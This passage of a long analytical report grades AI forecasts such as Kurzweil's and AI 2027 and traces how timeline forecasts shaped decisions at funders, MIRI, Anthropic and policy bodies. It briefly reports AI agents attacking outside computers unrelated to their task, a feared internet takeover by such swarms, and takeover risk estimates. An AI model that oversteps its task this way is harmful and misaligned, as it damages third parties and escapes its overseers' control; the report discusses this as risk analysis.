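Luu's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because he used a different list. But the two groups of volunteers had the same statements and instructions, and their figures still differed by 12 percentage points.

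Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and wear music players on their sleeves. The science journalist John Rennie points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil predicted in the same passage that people would typically carry at least a dozen computers, networked with one another.

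Rennie also noticed that a prediction, read generously, can describe only what already exists. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do some of a computer's work, that had already happened, and some of his listeners were probably carrying such devices.

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 long-distance travel would use intelligent roads while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The prediction scores 50% if the halves are graded separately, but zero if they are graded as one.

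A forecaster's score also depends on how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but he had no way to calculate what score to expect by chance. Holden Karnofsky, who graded science-fiction writers' predictions on his blog Cold Takes, had the same problem and concluded that readers must look at the predictions and judge for themselves.

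Luu's most serious criticism is that Kurzweil doesn't learn from his misses. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, 15 years later, he had pushed the date back 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. Thirty-four volunteers gave them about 3,000 grades, half of which were an outright "false". Two of the failed predictions, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true a few months later because of a pandemic, which shows that a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

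His forecasts about AI itself have held up better. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He has long predicted that a machine will pass as human by 2029. AI researchers thought that highly unrealistic when Rennie wrote in 2010, but few would think so now.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than Kurzweil's books because it gives many figures for specific dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company around the start of 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year.

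*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events are moving as fast as in the scenario, 2 if twice as fast and 0.5 if half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, a company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October. The multiplier is therefore roughly 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Counting to the end of June would make it 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, so scores over such short periods are rough.

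Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging over categories of prediction. The median for individual predictions was 84%. Averaging by category is more cautious because it stops a batch of similar predictions from dominating the score. In July 2026 a preliminary update raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the range was 70–90%.

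The multiplier also changes the dates of the scenario's takeoff, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in companies' computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

They also admitted that one of the scenario's supporting graphs mistakenly showed a curve that their own model had not produced. The graph showed the expected growth of AI's "time horizon", which here means the length of coding task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was running at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a correct run of the model. The same data can therefore count as a clear miss or as a hit, and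 a critic and a supporter could each accurately cite a curve that favors their view.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on track. For example, they had expected AI agents that order takeaway food or add up expenses in a spreadsheet to appear in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users. This judgment is closer to Kurzweil's self-assessment, since they were interpreting their own words. They conceded that some details were wrong, such as how often people would give agents instructions through workplace chat programs. Outsiders can recalculate the numerical results from a spreadsheet the two published.

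### Later, then earlier

Todd describes the year in the title of AI 2027 as the authors' mode, the single most likely outcome. It was never their median forecast, and the mode comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and by the end of 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published several revisions of their forecasts for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". An AI system counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these dates earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

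Most of their reasons were new measurements. They now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double steadily every four months, they reach one year about six months before they reach three, so this single judgement may account for about a third of his 18-month revision.

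By August the group had two more methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumed that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, that the amount by which uplift exceeded 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. That amount must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

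His overall median was earlier, November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his range extended to 2070. The two had built the model together and studied the same evidence, but their medians differed by more than two years.

### The assessment that moved the date

In November the group revised its forecast again, mainly because of a study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

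METR's main measurement was a score that combines many benchmarks. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

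In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

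Five days after the assessment appeared, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted it into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) By this measure, actual progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

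Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been under 4% in the most aggressive version of the authors' own model. About one in 25 of the events that a good forecaster rates at 4% should happen, so one surprise doesn't prove a model wrong. But the authors began looking for faults in the model rather than putting the result down to bad luck.

METR's estimate could also be too high. With the bottom of its range, 1.3, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.2 (1.3^0.8), which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues checked their new dates with several extrapolations, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the extrapolations start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic had published about its own staff and research.

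Other people also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano saw a risk of an AI takeover within a year and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. They were responding largely to the same document, so their revised forecasts are not independent evidence.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about what people were inferring from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that such a system would quickly become better than experts at everything else, because it may need real-world data that are slow to collect. METR's figures provide no evidence on that question.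 Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

This objection weakens the forecast for all white-collar work much more than the forecast for AI research. The authors deserve some credit for revising their dates in both directions, as forecasters who follow the evidence should be willing to do. In 2025 they moved the dates later, in 2026 they moved them earlier, and each time they published their reasons.

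### Who was too slow

Most other forecasters have underestimated AI. In October 2026 Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He had taken part in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make predictions about AI, and he graded his own answers along with other people's.

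| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
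| Work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were far too low, although they were higher than most other panellists'. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The 2022 persuasion tournament had a similar result. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

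Todd blames his own errors partly on caution. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how scores grow. Suppose a model's score starts at 2% and doubles every few months. Someone who sees it rise to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points per period will forecast 10% after four periods, but the score will be 32%.

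AI company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, and calls them only a little too optimistic. That description is fair for a government with years to prepare, but a customer who buys software on the promise of a feature in six months may disagree if it takes 18.

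*AI 2027* compares well with the other forecasts here. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The forecast was too low, though few people would have called it cautious when it was published.

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize-level problem by the end of 2027, and the median date in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers was about 2054. But AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

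Armstrong and Sotala had used another of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate the limits of forecasting. They distinguished "grind", steady work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. They argued that if human-level AI needed an insight, its date would be as hard to predict as that of a proof of the hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes result supports their point about uncertainty, but it also suggests that an unpredictable advance can come early. The need for new ideas is only a reason to expect a wide range of dates, though sceptics have often used it as a reason to expect a long wait.

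Sceptics did better on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd finds that it has had little. The forecasters who greatly underestimated progress in mathematics were about right on jobs. Scoring only benchmarks would miss this, and Todd's comparison contains many more questions about what AI can do than about what it has changed. His benchmark results also aren't independent, since they all reflect a single fast trend.

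### From milestones to the singularity

A good record on near-term milestones is a reason to trust the method that produced the forecasts. It is only weak evidence that a singularity will happen, because people with very different long-term expectations often make the same short-term predictions. Someone who thinks AI will keep improving at its present rate for decades and someone who expects runaway improvement to begin in 2027 will forecast much the same test scores for 2026. If the scores match those forecasts, they don't favor either view.

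A result can separate competing views only if they would have predicted it differently. This makes METR's evidence of acceleration more informative than a long list of correct benchmark forecasts, even with its wide range and missing pages. But it doesn't show a runaway, because METR's figures fit both an improvement rate that doubles once and then levels off and one that keeps rising. In Yudkowsky's terms, the data show that AI now contributes to its own improvement, but not that *k* is above 1.

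The grades *AI 2027* has received so far cover the part of its scenario in which revenue, computing power and test scores follow trends already visible in 2025. The intelligence explosion that made it famous begins in 2027. Success with the first part makes the authors worth listening to about the explosion, but there has been no earlier one on which to test their methods.

Scores are even less useful for working out what a forecast is for. Kurzweil says that he began collecting data on technology because inventors often fail through bad timing, and that he still uses his trends mainly to time his own projects. If so, he has used his forecasts as planning tools for decades, however others score them. They have also sold books, lectures and courses at Singularity University. Rennie saw the risk to customers who took them literally. If someone had read Kurzweil in 1999 and built a business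 on self-driving cars or instant speech translation for the following decade, the forecast would have changed a real decision, and they would probably have lost their money.

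## Records of decisions: where forecasts have changed plans

Someone who plans with forecasts should leave a dated forecast, a later decision, and some evidence that a different forecast would have led to a different decision. Most organisations leave only the first two. People can also cite a short timeline afterwards as a respectable reason for a grant or campaign that somebody already wanted. The order of the documents can rule out some explanations but can't show what a manager would otherwise have done.

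### Open Philanthropy's timeline reports

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had its own staff investigate when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known report in 2020. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her estimates ranged from about 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in its first 30 years, to about 10^41, roughly what all nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. She weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median date for when somebody could afford the training was about 2050.

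The report's influence on other forecasters is easier to see than its influence on grants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, names it among the models that shape expectations in research, industry and government. RAND also complains that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce such models. Many of Open Philanthropy's public grant pages give little more than the recipient, amount and purpose, so readers can't tell whether a forecast timeline affected the decision to fund.

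The dates suggest that the main decision came before the forecasting reports. Holden Karnofsky had made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy by 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In 2020, Cotra put the chance by 2036 at about 15%. In 2021, her colleague Tom Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, using little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it. These two reports could have led Open Philanthropy to reconsider its priority, but they came years too late to have caused it.

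In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to about 35%. She expected this to change little. In theory Open Philanthropy should now spend more on AI relative to its other causes, but it had already wanted to and lacked the staff to find and assess good grants. She expected her own behaviour to change mainly in that she would express urgency more forcefully when recruiting people. This is unusually direct evidence that a carefully built forecast can affect a movement's recruitment more than its spending.

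By 2026 the funder was citing shorter timelines as one reason for rapidly increasing its spending, though it might have spent more anyway because it expected new donations.

### Career advice and a change of strategy

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, citing the possibility that AGI would arrive by 2030. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years, so the forecast probably didn't determine which cause it preferred. The date better explains why it chose to concentrate on that cause. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2025 would finish in 2031, and an adviser who expects AGI before then has reason to recommend something quicker.

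A few months later, the organisation's new video channel released a dramatisation of *AI 2027* that attracted millions of views. The same expectation of early AGI therefore helped the organisation allocate staff and reach new people.

MIRI made a larger change based on a much vaguer forecast. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities from research to policy and public communication, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built superintelligence. They gave no date for superintelligence, and their argument didn't need one, since it depended only on superintelligence arriving before alignment was solved. If they expected alignment to take several decades, a five-year delay in superintelligence would not have changed their decision.

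MIRI admitted in December 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, but it didn't turn to campaigning for more than two years. In the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, politicians and journalists suddenly became interested in the risk of human extinction from AI. MIRI probably changed course then because it had this new audience, though its pessimism explains what it said.

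### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has written a forecast into its safety policy. The policy sets thresholds that call for further precautions, and one of these thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

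The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" such a doubling. Expectation matters because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In a stock market filing on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

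This declaration probably depended on the forecast. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk assessment. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Because the measurements were so close to the threshold, a rule based only on observation could have left the question open for months. The wording of the threshold also mattered, and it was recent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous edition.

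Outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them.

It is also unclear how much the declaration changed. The policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems, and testing models' alignment more systematically. On 10 November the company said only that it was still evaluating the implications. The visible changes came on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, dozens of whom had already moved.

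Anthropic's chief executive had argued for slowing down before the company declared the threshold met. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also committed Anthropic in the essay to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

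He also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. His change of mind therefore depended on what researchers could now do as well as on how soon he expected trouble.

Sceptics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company loses least if everyone slows down together. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. The November delay went a little further than this conclusion suggested, since the company acted without waiting for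 its rivals. But its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious sacrifice.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each new leading model, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI is six model generations away from the level he fears, so the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so his proposed law might provide roughly the time he wanted, but the voluntary promise would not. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because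 researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

### A prediction, then a plan

The AI Futures Project has tried to keep its forecasts separate from its advice. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and aims only at accuracy. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) instead offers "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan also makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and relies on deterrence in which countries can destroy one another's computing power.

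The group spent most of the year before July 2026 on this plan. During that year its members moved their forecasts later and then earlier, but did not abandon the project. As with project C in the earlier planning example, a plan can suit such a wide range of dates that revising the forecast does not change the plan.

The revision of November 2026 had more effect. Once Lifland and colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI work, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They thought companies were not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They had already been working on proposals to slow American development before they published their August forecasts, so the new date changed how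 soon they wanted action more than it changed their goal.

Amodei and Lifland both expect very powerful AI soon, but they disagree about a pause, mainly because they disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

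### Do short timelines feed the race?

Some critics think short timelines are self-fulfilling, because a company or government that believes them will spend more and take greater risks to build the technology first, and its rivals will do the same.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the example critics cite most often. He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms were each increasing the effective scale of AI training by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they would increase it by a factor of 10,000 over four years, which he thought could plausibly produce AGI by 2027. He urged the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, keep its lead over China and prepare for a government-led AGI project. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme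 modelled on the Manhattan Project. The timing fits the critics' argument, but American officials were already worried about China, and the commission might have made the same recommendation without the essays.

Aschenbrenner also announced an investment firm around the time he published. According to The Wall Street Journal, its fund managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025 and had gained 47% in the first half of that year. A fund that loses money if its forecast is wrong is using that forecast to plan. Its profits don't confirm that AGI is near, though, because shares in chip and power companies rise when companies build data centres, whatever the data centres achieve. The firm also gave Aschenbrenner a financial reason to want others to share his expectations, although a sincere believer would have invested too.

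The usual reply is that the race between AI companies wouldn't slow if independent forecasters kept quiet. The companies have better information about their own progress than outside forecasters do, and Anthropic used forecasts it never published when it declared its threshold met. Commercial competition also gives them a reason to hurry. Silence from independent forecasters would, however, leave voters and regulators less informed about how fast the companies were moving.

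This reply is persuasive for 2026 but less so for 2010, when DeepMind's founders could find few investors who took AGI seriously, and persuading one could make a real difference. Amodei concedes that a safety-minded company that leads the field also "accelerates the field". Today the advice attached to a timeline probably matters more than the date. Aschenbrenner used an early date to argue for winning the race, and the AI Futures Project uses one to argue for a treaty.

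### What officials do with forecasts

Officials can encounter these forecasts through scenario exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies and respond to events as AI improves. Researchers developed one such game, *Intelligence Rising*, and its organisers had run 43 sessions by 2024, repeatedly seeing races between players become unstable. Public accounts of these games describe what players learned, but seldom identify a budget or rule that an official changed afterwards. What players do in a game can also shape the next scenario that officials read, since the AI Futures Project drew on exercises and conversations with policymakers when it wrote its plan.

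Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause in AI development, he worried that China would not pause too. Two months later, the White House published its AI strategy under the title *Winning the Race*. The policy still went in the opposite direction from the one most of the forecast's authors would have preferred.

RAND's report offers one explanation, which is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows very little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. RAND therefore recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date or the danger would differ under different policies. *AI 2040* gives two dates in this form, 2030 without government action and 2040 with it, although they come from a scenario written to support a policy.

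RAND also wants officials to prepare for transformative AI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability. Some policies, such as hiring experts who can evaluate AI systems, make sense whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Security rules should be based on what AI can demonstrably do, and help for workers should be ready in advance but respond to actual job losses. If officials followed this advice, few of their decisions would depend on a precise arrival date.

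The report goes too far when it calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "of limited operational consequence". An evaluation team that takes two years to build would be ready in 2028, too late for the first date but in time for the second. The report's account of the evidence also warrants some caution. Language models drafted most of the text and people checked it, but the report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, which Katja Grace had corrected ten years earlier.

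RAND suggests naming in advance the developments that should make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But it advises against tying each one to an automatic response, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones and policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. This advice is sensible for a government that can't foresee the circumstances, but it also allows officials to reconsider their plans without changing them.

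### Applying the four tests

Three of the four tests for a forecast apply to decisions already made.

| Decision | Could outsiders check the forecast? | Did the forecast move both ways? | Did the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants | Yes, in part | Cotra's moved earlier in 2022 | Little at first, more by 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours' focus on AGI | Yes, in part | It relied on several forecasters | Probably, for the timing |
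| MIRI's turn to policy | No, it had no date | Not applicable | On the order of events, not a date |
| Anthropic's declaration | No | Unknown | Very probably |
| Aschenbrenner's fund | Yes, in part | Unknown | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's call for a pause | Yes, if nobody slows down | Yes | For the urgency, not the goal |

Outsiders can't check the case where a forecast most clearly decided the outcome, Anthropic's declaration. They can examine the AI Futures Project's forecasts much more easily, but a successful pause would keep anyone from learning whether its 2027 date was right. The group openly addresses this by forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows down.

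The fourth test, how people respond when a forecast fails, mostly can't be applied yet because few of the forecast dates have passed, though Anthropic has admitted to investors that it once didn't notice an acceleration until afterwards. It has also said that it may extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January 2027. Because the company announced this condition in advance, it can't have invented the condition later to justify an extension, but it hasn't published a standard that would let others judge whether the progress is enough.
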